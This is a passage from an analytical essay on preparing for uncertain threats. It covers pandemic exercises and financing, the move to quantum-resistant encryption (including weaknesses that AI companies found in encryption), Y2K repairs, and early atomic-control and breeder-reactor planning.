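In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) said it "broadly agrees" with the Inquiry's recommendations. It had already created a single cabinet committee for resilience and was writing plans for individual catastrophic risks, with named trigger points and decision-makers. But it rejected the advice to stop putting one department in charge of preparing for each of these risks. Ministers also did not adopt the proposal that Hallett considered most important, an independent statutory body to assess the country's preparedness (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

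The next rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, took place in autumn 2025 and involved thousands of people. According to a written statement to the UK Parliament, it used a fictional new enterovirus, which is a type of virus that usually causes mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Pegasus covered containment, which participants in Cygnus could not practise because that exercise began in the seventh week of an imagined pandemic. The UK Government used early findings from Pegasus in its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 document in 2026.

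Hallett wanted governments to publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan within six. The government promised its full report on Pegasus for winter 2026, about a year after the main phases. It can argue that the exercise did not end with those phases, because it had planned a fourth, on recovery, for summer 2026. Outsiders can at least follow progress more easily than they could after Cygnus, because the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard on how the government is carrying out the Inquiry's recommendations.

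### Crimson Contagion

The United States held a large pandemic exercise months before Covid-19. The Department of Health and Human Services ran the exercise, called Crimson Contagion, from January to August 2019 with nineteen federal departments and agencies and twelve states. In the scenario, travellers brought a new influenza virus from China to Chicago, and 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died.

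In a draft report in October 2019, the department found that it lacked a clear source of money for the response, that federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge, and that the country could not make enough protective equipment. All three problems returned in 2020. The first American case came only about three months after the draft. Congress could have clarified budgets or powers in that time, but three months was too short to build the factories needed to make enough masks, so the draft was only partly the ignored warning that people often call it.

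The government's failure to restock masks is better evidence of neglect. The national stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks health workers need, during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the government had still not fully replaced them ten years later.

The exercise also left out one of the worst problems of early 2020, the shortage of working tests. Participants faced a strain of influenza that laboratories already knew how to detect, so they did not have to create a test. In February 2020 the test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention turned out to be faulty. Emergency rules required other laboratories to get federal approval before using their own tests, and regulators did not relax this requirement until 29 February.

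### What South Korea's exercise changed

South Korea handled MERS badly in 2015. A single traveller started an outbreak that infected 186 people and killed 38, and the authorities quarantined about 17,000. Afterwards the government added isolation rooms and spare hospital beds, and created a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It also changed the law so that regulators could approve commercial tests in an emergency. The country confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on 20 January 2020, and regulators approved a commercial test on 4 February.

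On 17 December 2019, about two dozen South Korean specialists rehearsed their response to an outbreak much like COVID-19. In their scenario, a family returned from China with pneumonia of unknown cause and infected colleagues and medical staff. The team worked out how to identify an unknown virus and test for it. Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, told Reuters in March 2020 that it had saved a lot of time and that its resemblance to real events was luck.

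This account comes from the organisers, and no comparison shows how long the work would have taken without the exercise. Laboratories in other countries, including one in Berlin, had not held this exercise but designed tests within days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January. The beds, the laboratory network and the emergency approval law all existed before December 2019. Taiwan also expanded testing and isolated contacts quickly, which Hallett attributes to its experience of SARS, a related disease, in 2003. The exercise therefore probably gave South Korea a slightly earlier start with testing, and the reforms after MERS made the larger difference.

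In 2016 the British health department knew enough about South Korea's reforms to ask for a briefing on their origins. South Korea may have acted because its hospitals had failed publicly and people had died, whereas Exercise Alice was only a simulation. If so, exercises put much less pressure on governments than real failures do, and governments need some other source of pressure to finish the work.

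### The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility

The World Bank's Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility had money, a legal contract and a precise trigger, but it still paid late. The bank set it up in 2016 to get money to the poorest countries quickly enough to help stop outbreaks becoming pandemics, according to the bank's page *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Much of the money came from insurance. In 2017 the bank sold a $320 million bond to investors, who earned high interest but would lose some or all of their capital if an outbreak met certain conditions.

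The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility's insurance covered Ebola only if, among other conditions, the disease killed at least 20 people in a second country. The epidemic that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but only a few of them in neighbouring Uganda, so the insurance paid nothing. A smaller cash fund, meant for outbreaks that did not qualify for the insurance, paid $61.4 million towards that epidemic and an earlier one in the same country, according to Inspenonline's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility allocates $195m to low income countries*. The condition did not fit the facility's purpose well, because a country that kept the disease within its borders could not collect the insurance.

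For a coronavirus, the outbreak had to have lasted 12 weeks, with enough cases and deaths in more than one country, and cases in poor countries had to be still growing. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, counts seven conditions in all. The dates show what they meant in practice:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 March | The World Health Organization calls Covid-19 a pandemic |
| 31 March | The growth rate meets the last condition |
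| 16 April | The independent calculation agent confirms that all conditions are met |
| 27 April | The facility's board divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The countries have received all the money |

Artemis, a news service for this kind of insurance, identified the growth rate as the last condition to be met. The remaining dates after March are from the World Bank (2020). The facility could not have helped prevent the pandemic, because even the 12-week waiting period ended after the pandemic was declared. When the trigger conditions were met, the poorest countries had reported 4,653 cases, or 0.62 per cent of the world total. That implies about 750,000 cases worldwide, which matches the count at the end of March. By 24 April, while the agent checked the figures and the board prepared to meet, the number of cases in those countries had grown more than sevenfold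 to 35,195.

The payment averaged about $3 million per country and was the most the contract allowed for a coronavirus, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). Investors in the bond lost $132.5 million. Meenan notes that the facility paid out more in total than the public money invested in it. Donors therefore got good value for their money, even though the contract failed in its main purpose.

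The conditions were strict because investors wanted figures that nobody could dispute, and because they charge more to insure against small outbreaks, most of which die out. But confirmed cases are a particularly poor trigger, because countries with few laboratories confirm few cases. A contract could release a small sum after the first credible report and the rest once the figures were firm. To pay in time, it would sometimes have to pay for false alarms. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

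### Which causes are more than hindsight?

After a disaster, almost any gap in a plan looks obvious. The case that planners should have acted is stronger when it rests on evidence they had beforehand. The four main causes of these failures differ in what evidence planners had at the time.

Missing stock and missing authority are the best-established reasons that emergency plans have failed. Inspectors could have counted the dispersant in Alaska or the respirators in the American stockpile at any time. In July 2026, Britain's Covid Inquiry reported that the government had wasted billions of pounds on protective equipment during the pandemic (Civil Service World, *Covid Inquiry*, 2026). It also called the expectation that pharmacists would buy their own equipment "a major failure in planning" (Krol, *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE*, 2026).

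The slow trigger was also visible in advance. The bond's terms were available from 2017, and by 2019 the Ebola epidemic had shown that a severe outbreak could fail to qualify for a payout.

British officials did not act on all the lessons from their pandemic exercises, but it is less clear how much difference this made. Hallett judges that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on them. However, most of the 22 lessons from Exercise Cygnus were about coping with a severe influenza pandemic. Completing all 22 would have helped care homes and hospitals but would not have created mass testing. The neglected actions from the lesser-known Exercise Alice were closer to what the country needed in early 2020.

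Criticism of the choice of scenario relies the most on hindsight. Influenza was and remains a reasonable first concern, and no planner could have known that the next pandemic would be a coronavirus. But planning for only one kind of pandemic was an avoidable mistake. George Osborne, chancellor until 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western treasury had planned for people to stay at home for months. Yet the committee that met in February 2017 had asked officials to consider whether non-essential workers should stay at home, to study pandemics with different characteristics and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. Officials left all three requests out of the readiness board's work plan.

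Inquiries also tend to make neglect look more unusual than it was. Hallett's team examined the papers on pandemics because a pandemic happened. A Cabinet Office witness counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced officials to drop other work. Similar lists of unfinished lessons probably exist for disasters that never happened. Nobody has shown how often organizations that complete such lists do better in the next emergency.

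### The defence of flawed planning

A common defence is that planning is useful even if the plan is not, because people learn who does what and whom to call. Oliver Dowden, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for a no-deal Brexit, had made Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff whom it could redeploy, built up stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. Michael Gove, another former Cabinet Office minister, agreed.

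Both men were defending a decision that had delayed pandemic work, so their testimony deserves caution. But the staff and medicines did exist, and they came from preparations for a no-deal exit that never happened. After Cygnus, officials had also drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic. The government drew on it for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in a few days in March 2020.

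There is less evidence for the relationships themselves. In Alaska, five overlapping plans set out how more than a dozen organizations should work together, but officials still spent the first hours waiting for someone else to decide. Participants in Cygnus relied more on their memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic than on the written plans. Such memories help only while the same people stay in their jobs, and Hallett names rapid staff turnover as one reason Britain kept forgetting what it had learned. A ministry that rehearses a plan for AI job losses would therefore have to repeat the exercise every few years to maintain its contacts.

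## What does the move to quantum-resistant encryption show about acting before a threat exists?

British officials had four years between Exercise Alice and Covid-19 but did not finish acting on most of the exercise's lessons. Cryptographers have used their time much better. Since 2016 they have designed, attacked and standardized replacements for the encryption that protects most internet traffic, because a large quantum computer could break that encryption. Nobody has built one yet. In December 2026 the replacements became urgent for a reason their designers had not planned for.

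### Why a quantum computer would break today's encryption

Two computers that have never been in contact need a shared secret key before they can exchange private messages. Public-key encryption lets them agree on one over an open line. In RSA, one of the most common methods, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting the message requires the two primes. Multiplying the primes takes a fraction of a second, but nobody has found a way to recover them from a product of 617 digits, a common size, on an ordinary computer in any useful time.

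In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way to factor numbers with a quantum computer. To factor 15, for example, you divide successive powers of 2 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 2, 4, 8, 1, then 2, 4, 8, 1 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. You then raise 2 to half that length, which gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find where it repeats. A quantum computer could work on a vast number of powers together and make them interfere like waves, so that a measurement reveals the pattern's length. A variant of the method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main public-key system.

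Once two computers share a key, they switch to a faster kind of encryption that a quantum computer would only weaken, and longer keys make up for that. But a spy who records the whole conversation today also records the exchange that set up the key. With a quantum computer, the spy could later work out the key and read everything, even if the encryption had been upgraded since the recording. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose, as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*.

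### Mosca's inequality

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that organizations must replace their encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data has to stay secret for a long time. He is known for expressing this as an inequality, which Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* sets out. In it, x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years needed to change the systems, and z is the number of years until a machine can break the old encryption. If x + y is greater than z, it is already too late to protect everything.

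Suppose x is 10, y is 8 and z is 15. An organization that starts now finishes in year 8. The last message it sends under the old system has to stay secret until year 18, but the machine arrives in year 15. Messages from the first five years will no longer be sensitive by then, but the three years' worth sent between years 5 and 8 will be exposed. The organization could avoid this by finishing in five years instead of eight. If it waits two years before starting, the exposure grows to five years' worth.

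A one-year change in z, the time until the machine arrives, affects the result as much as a one-year change in y, the lead time. Lead time matters more to the planner because it is easier to estimate and the organization can shorten it. A long lead time also makes the arrival date less important to the decision. Here x + y is 18 years, so an adviser who expects the machine in 8 years and one who expects it in 17 should both recommend starting now. Only someone confident that the machine is more than 18 years away can justify waiting.

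The inequality also works with probabilities. *AI Encryption Warning*, by the security company Hive Systems, cites a Global Risk Institute survey in which experts put the chance of a suitable machine within ten years at 28 to 49 per cent. If an organization's x and y add up to ten years, that is also the chance that it is already too late. The experts' estimates have no track record behind them. In April 2015 Mosca gave a one-in-seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026. None has, but he thought that outcome more likely anyway, so it is almost no evidence about his judgement.

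The inequality leaves out the cost of an attack. A spy must have recorded the data and still want it, and whoever owns the first machines will probably use them on the most valuable secrets. Diplomatic cables and genetic records may need protection for decades, while a shop's card payment data is of little use after the cards expire. An organization therefore needs to work out x separately for each kind of data and start by moving the data that must stay secret longest to quantum-resistant encryption.

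### How cryptographers chose the replacements

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers worldwide to propose replacements. It received 82 submissions, accepted 69 as complete, and published them so that anyone could try to break them.

Many of the candidate schemes failed, some very late. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, broke the smallest version of Rainbow, one of three finalists for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July NIST kept the scheme SIKE under consideration for a further round. Within weeks Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven showed how to break it in about an hour on a single processor core, even though its central idea had been public for eleven years. NIST had standardized neither scheme. These failures show why an open contest was worth the time, but also that a scheme can survive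 years of expert attention and still be weak.

NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. ML-KEM sets up shared keys, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA provide digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In case lattices proved weak, NIST included SLH-DSA, which uses different mathematics, and in March 2025 it chose a non-lattice backup for ML-KEM. It is still assessing more signature schemes, and its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists a May 2026 report on their second round.

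The replacements have drawbacks, including larger signatures. A signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for a comparable RSA signature, according to Regenscheid (2026), a NIST official. A web browser can handle the larger size, but it could be a serious problem for satellite navigation or for cars that exchange short radio messages.

The competition took eight years, and most organizations could not sensibly begin replacing their systems until it ended. If NIST had waited for a working quantum computer, the old encryption would already have been broken when the competition began. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* contrasts broken encryption with ordinary security failures. A company can patch a software bug or remove a corrupt employee soon after discovering the problem, but it cannot quickly fix broken cryptography unless a replacement is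 ready.

### Deadlines and progress in late 2026

Governments have set dates for moving to quantum-resistant encryption without knowing when a quantum computer able to break current encryption will arrive, and they have been bringing those dates forward. In October 2026, Ivezic counted 162 milestones in 24 jurisdictions and found that regulators keep choosing earlier dates (*PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones*, 2026). In its 2024 draft timetable, NIST proposed discouraging only the weaker versions of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030. In the final version, from October 2026, it discourages all approved key sizes after that year (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). President Trump had signed an order in June 2026 setting earlier dates for the most important federal systems. Microsoft, which had planned to finish by 2033, also brought its timetable forward (Muncaster, *Microsoft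 Accelerates Quantum-Safe Push with New Timeline*, 2026).

| Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|
| New equipment for US national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Most important US federal systems: setting up keys | 2030 |
| Most important US federal systems: digital signatures | 2031 |
| Highest-priority systems in Britain | 2031 |
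| All other US federal systems | 2035 |

The later date for signatures is consistent with Mosca's inequality. A forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so x, the time a signature must stay trustworthy, is almost zero for a signature that people check once and discard. It is much larger for signatures that must last for decades, such as those a satellite uses to check its software updates.

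Adoption has been quickest where a few companies control the software. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, used post-quantum encryption to set up keys. Most people got it through a browser update without noticing. But websites had barely begun to replace the certificates that prove their identity. High adoption in web traffic is therefore weak evidence of progress in banks' internal systems, factory equipment or devices with cryptography built into a chip.

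Estimates of how large the machine must be have also changed. In 2019 researchers calculated that breaking RSA with a 617-digit key would take 20 million qubits, the quantum equivalent of bits. In 2025 a researcher at Google reduced the estimate to under one million. The reduction came from better methods, so anyone judging z only by the size of existing machines would have missed it.

### AI finds weaknesses first

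On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. They said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration at once. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) gave a little more detail in a joint statement with the AI developer OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. NIST's new standards do not have these weaknesses. The companies have not published the methods or named the affected systems. Hive Systems reports that the NSA told operators to flag every elliptic curve except the two largest.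 The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda takes this as a sign that the common smaller curves may be weaker than people thought, but other experts point out that the NSA discouraged small curves years ago.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies defend such research by arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time and that rivals could make the same discoveries.

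If the companies are right, the programme has helped against a threat it was not designed for. The NSA could recommend finished standards the day it issued its warning only because NIST had begun work on them ten years earlier. The benefit was partly luck, since AI might have found a serious weakness in the replacements instead.

On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on the type of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of these schemes. The attack matters because it shows that enlarging each lattice component would increase resistance to quantum attack much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.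 NIST's standards instead add more components of a fixed size to gain strength, but CIRG expects the attack to improve and does not know whether it will ever become practical.

CIRG still recommends moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far less effort. It also advises organizations to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly, so that the plan can withstand the failure of any one scheme. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, also regards the ability to switch as the real measure of readiness.

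Anthropic and OpenAI now intend to finish migrating their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. If they succeed, it will show that their migration time, y, was not fixed by engineering constraints and depended heavily on how much they wanted to hurry. Companies that write their own software and have plenty of money may therefore have lost little by waiting. The owner of a satellite or a hospital scanner cannot speed up the work in the same way.

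The warnings also caused problems. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged, and one US official felt the need to say that people did not have to hoard food.

### Did the year-2000 repairs work?

If organizations finish replacing their encryption and no disaster follows, some people will say that the danger was exaggerated. People said the same about the year-2000 problem. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers understood that fault completely and knew when it would occur, whereas the arrival date of a quantum computer that can break current encryption is uncertain.

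The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put America's share at about $100 billion. Both figures are rough, partly because many organizations also replaced old computers that they would soon have replaced anyway.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and critics pointed out that this was also true in countries that had prepared much less. Italy and Russia both started late, and the US State Department was worried enough to let non-essential staff leave its embassies in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova, but none of these countries suffered a serious breakdown. Many small American firms had done nothing, and most were fine. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that waiting and repairing whatever failed would have been cheaper for most systems.

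This comparison is weaker than it looks. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did, and its workers were more used to doing tasks by hand. Late starters could also use repairs that others had paid for, because software companies that corrected a product usually did so for all their customers. The small firms that did nothing mostly used these corrected products. Their good luck shows that they didn't need programmes of their own, but not what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything.

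More direct evidence shows that the fault was real. Well before 2000, the tills at a Michigan grocery shop crashed when customers paid with cards due to expire that year. Unrepaired systems also often failed when engineers set their clocks forward. Some faults were not fixed in time. In the first months of 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and gave them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

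The repairs to banks, payrolls and other large linked systems were probably worth making, since tests had shown that many would fail and a failure could spread. The case is much weaker for the last rounds of checks on simple equipment and small businesses, where waiting for a fault would usually have cost little. The experience of less prepared countries is evidence mainly against spending on these later checks.

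The encryption programme will be even harder to judge. A wrong date on a payslip is obvious to the person who receives it, but a government that can read another's old messages has a strong reason to hide it. If no one has reported an attack after 2035, that could mean that the migration worked, that nobody built a quantum computer able to break the old encryption, or that somebody built one and kept it secret.

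### What made early action possible

Both programmes began with a precise threat. Shor's algorithm showed which encryption systems would fail, and why, decades before anyone could build the hardware to run it. Some dangers from advanced AI are nearly as specific, such as its use to find flaws in software and encryption. Others are much vaguer, and nobody can describe how an AI system might escape human control, or which jobs will disappear, in enough detail to list everything that needs replacing.

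People could also test the remedies before the threat arrived. Castryck and Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, and engineers preparing for the year 2000 could test their fixes by setting a clock forward. People planning for AI can test some of their remedies early too. A finance ministry can use its payment system in an ordinary recession to find out whether it reaches a million people. A developer can test a safeguard on its current models, but the result may not hold for a more capable model that behaves differently.

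Quantum-resistant encryption is useful even if the forecast date is wrong, as the events of December 2026 suggest. An organization that adopts it also gains protection without waiting for its rivals. Better computer security has similar advantages for AI, but a country that limits AI development could fall behind if others do not do the same.

The clearest parallel with advanced AI is that preparation takes time. A law has no stored secrets to protect, so x is zero, and the law will be late if y, the time needed to prepare, exceeds z, the time until the technology arrives. If a new tax takes two years to pass and put into operation, and has to be ready before an intelligence explosion, the chance that it is already too late is 10 to 20 per cent on Erdil's estimate and more than half on Kokotajlo's.

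## How did planners fare with atomic energy, breeder reactors and digital photography?

The scientists who began planning in 1944 for a world with atomic weapons were right about much of what would happen but had little influence on it. The control they wanted needed the consent of both the United States and the Soviet Union, whereas any organization can adopt quantum-resistant encryption without waiting for its rivals. Governments later spent billions on breeder reactors after forecasting a uranium shortage that never came. Kodak's managers saw digital photography coming, but the company still lost most of its business.

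### What the atomic scientists foresaw

The Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, began partly from fear that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 its scientists in Chicago had finished most of their share of the work and had time to think about the postwar years. Their first long study, dated 18 November 1944, is known as the Jeffries report after Zay Jeffries, the metallurgist who proposed it. Historians mostly remember its call for international regulation of atomic weapons. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, points out that it was also a plan for a new scientific field, including nuclear medicine and power reactors.

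The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the project. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. In *Bohr Letter to UN*, Bohr (1950) quotes his memorandum of July 1944, in which he warned that "a perpetual menace to human security" might outweigh any temporary advantage.

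In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago made the most detailed forecast, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They expected an arms race to begin no later than the morning after the United States revealed the bomb. They advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning and preferred a demonstration to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

They tried to make this advice hold whether or not control was possible. If agreement on control was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it depended on. If not, the United States would gain by revealing nothing for as long as it could, because every year of delay would lengthen its lead. They admitted one exception, which was that Congress might stop funding the work without a demonstration, and the lead would then shrink.

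Insiders disagreed widely about how long the American monopoly would last, which mattered to every proposal. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, gave a much shorter estimate than General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, according to the US Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. The October 1945 figure comes from a State Department record of a meeting of cabinet secretaries.

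| Who made the estimate | Years until the monopoly ended | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 3–4 | 1947–48 |
| Groves, spring 1945 | 20 | 1965 |
| Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | 3–4 after the bomb became public | 1948–49 |
| Scientists cited at the October 1945 meeting | 5–15 | 1950–60 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Groves, who had the most secret information, made the worst estimate of when it would do so. He was relying partly on control of uranium ore. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that in December 1945 he claimed an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's uranium output. He treated the effort to corner the ore as a state secret, so few people could question his reasoning. Franck's group did not need his figures to conclude that a country covering a fifth of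 the earth's land was very unlikely to lack large uranium deposits.

The physicist William Shurcliff, an adviser to Bush, disagreed with those who thought secrecy was useless. In December 1944 he argued that it could gain years, perhaps decades. He had worked on captured German equipment and knew how often Allied engineers had failed to understand a device until they had one in their hands. Shurcliff did not know that Soviet spies were already inside the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. But Wellerstein (2013), in *Shurcliff on Secrecy*, notes that even with detailed designs the Soviet Union needed a tremendous effort to build a bomb, and that information was not the main factor in how soon it had one.

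The scientists predicted less accurately what would follow the first Soviet test. Franck and colleagues thought other nations might catch up with the United States within eight to ten years, but in 1955 the Soviet Union had roughly 200 warheads and the United States about 2,400. The only alternative to international control they knew of was to disperse America's cities and industries. Bush came closer to the later theory of deterrence in a covering note to Shurcliff's memo, where he remarked that a surprise attack would not prevent retaliation if the victim's weapons were well protected underground. Bohr expected later bomb programmes to be easier than they proved, according to a recollection in The New York Review of Books.

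### Why good forecasts did not become policy

In September 1944, before Roosevelt's own advisers had put their case for openness to him, he and Churchill met at his home in Hyde Park and rejected the idea of telling the world about the atomic project in order to bring it under international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944).

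Roosevelt showed this agreement to none of his advisers. Bush guessed at some of its contents and, with Conant, drafted an alternative for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. They proposed a free exchange of scientific information, supervised by an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and factory. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the agreement he had signed, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. Churchill sent him a photograph of it with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

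In May 1945 Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise the new president, Harry Truman, on using the bomb and on policy after the war. Bush and Conant sat on it, but so did James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who wanted to use the American monopoly on the bomb to make the Soviet Union more manageable. The committee also heard from companies that had built the bomb's factories, including DuPont and Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak (*The Manhattan Project* lists those present). The committee decided to keep American superiority while seeking agreements with Moscow. On 1 June, ten days before Franck's group finished its report, it recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning.

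The committee did then take some of the scientists' advice by urging Truman to tell the Soviet Union that the bomb existed and suggest talks about it. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and did not mention talks. Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb.

Bohr's plan might have done the United States little harm, because Stalin already had the secret it would have given away. But it might not have achieved anything. Bohr expected the Soviet Union to welcome an approach and cooperate loyally, and he had much less evidence for that than for his prediction of an arms race.

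### The Baruch Plan

By late 1945 the public knew about the bomb and international control had become official American policy, but it was still hard to see how such control would work. At the October meeting, Byrnes said that any scheme depended on free inspection and that American representatives could hardly move around Romania and Bulgaria, let alone the Soviet Union.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed a way to rely less on inspectors. An international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a country's enrichment plant had a peaceful purpose, because any country that had its own would be breaking the rules. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no country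 would hold most of them if the system collapsed.

The scheme's designers hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding material that would make it useless for bombs, an idea Franck's group had also mentioned. But they conceded that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists criticised the idea soon after publication, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience has not supported it.

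Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept much of the scheme but added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. He also wanted Soviet uranium resources surveyed early on, with the United States giving up its bombs only at the end. Five days after Baruch's presentation, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which countries would destroy all atomic weapons within three months and arrange to check compliance afterwards.

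Under either plan, the country that moved first would have lost the most if the other then walked away. Moving in stages can reduce this risk only if each side gives up something of similar value at each step, and the two governments did not agree on what their concessions were worth. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it.

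American officials did not know the value of their atomic monopoly. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that needed 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. When David Lilienthal told Truman the true number in 1947, Truman was visibly shocked. If American leaders had known how small the monopoly was and how soon it would end, they might have offered better terms for giving it up. They might equally have kept it, because they were sending their troops home and feared the Soviet army in Europe.

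Zaidi and Dafoe think better planning would not have produced an agreement. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted "freedom to pursue its own policies" without outside control. The evidence supports their view, though historians know far more about American decisions than about Soviet ones. Secrecy and poor timing explain why the scientists' advice arrived late and in pieces, but distrust would probably have defeated it even if it had come early. Even so, Los Alamos National Laboratory counts today's nuclear safeguards as part of the Baruch Plan's legacy.

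### Breeder reactors

The fear of scarce uranium that shaped the plans of 1946 also led governments to spend heavily on breeder reactors. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238, which ordinary reactors barely use. A breeder reactor turns uranium-238 into plutonium and makes more fuel than it consumes. In principle, it can get dozens of times more energy from each tonne of uranium.

The need for breeder reactors depended on how many ordinary reactors the world would build. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. In 1967, after a rush of orders from electricity companies, it raised the forecast to about 150. Actual capacity in 1980 was about 52 gigawatts, much closer to the 1962 forecast. By the early 1970s the commission expected around a thousand large reactors by 2000, but the country had 104 that year.

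Much of the error came from assuming that American electricity use would keep growing by about 7 per cent a year, as it had for decades. At that rate it would have risen almost sixfold between 1974 and 2000, but growth slowed after the oil shock and consumption only doubled. High interest rates, long delays and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 also discouraged companies from building reactors.

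If the forecast had been right, the worry about uranium would have been reasonable. A large reactor uses about 200 tonnes of natural uranium a year, so a thousand of them would need 6 million tonnes over 30 years. In 1977 the main international survey estimated resources outside the communist countries at a little over 4 million tonnes. The price rose from about $7 a pound in 1973 to more than $40 a few years later, which seemed to confirm the danger. But the high price also led to more prospecting, which uncovered rich deposits in Canada and Australia just as demand was falling short of the forecast. By 1990 the price had fallen to about $10 a pound.

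Governments had committed to breeders well before then. In 1971 President Nixon called the breeder the country's best hope for clean and economical energy and set a target of demonstrating one by 1980. The demonstration reactor, planned for Clinch River in Tennessee, was supposed to cost about $400 million. By the time Congress stopped funding it in 1983, the government had spent well over $1 billion without building the reactor, and the estimated total had risen to several billion.

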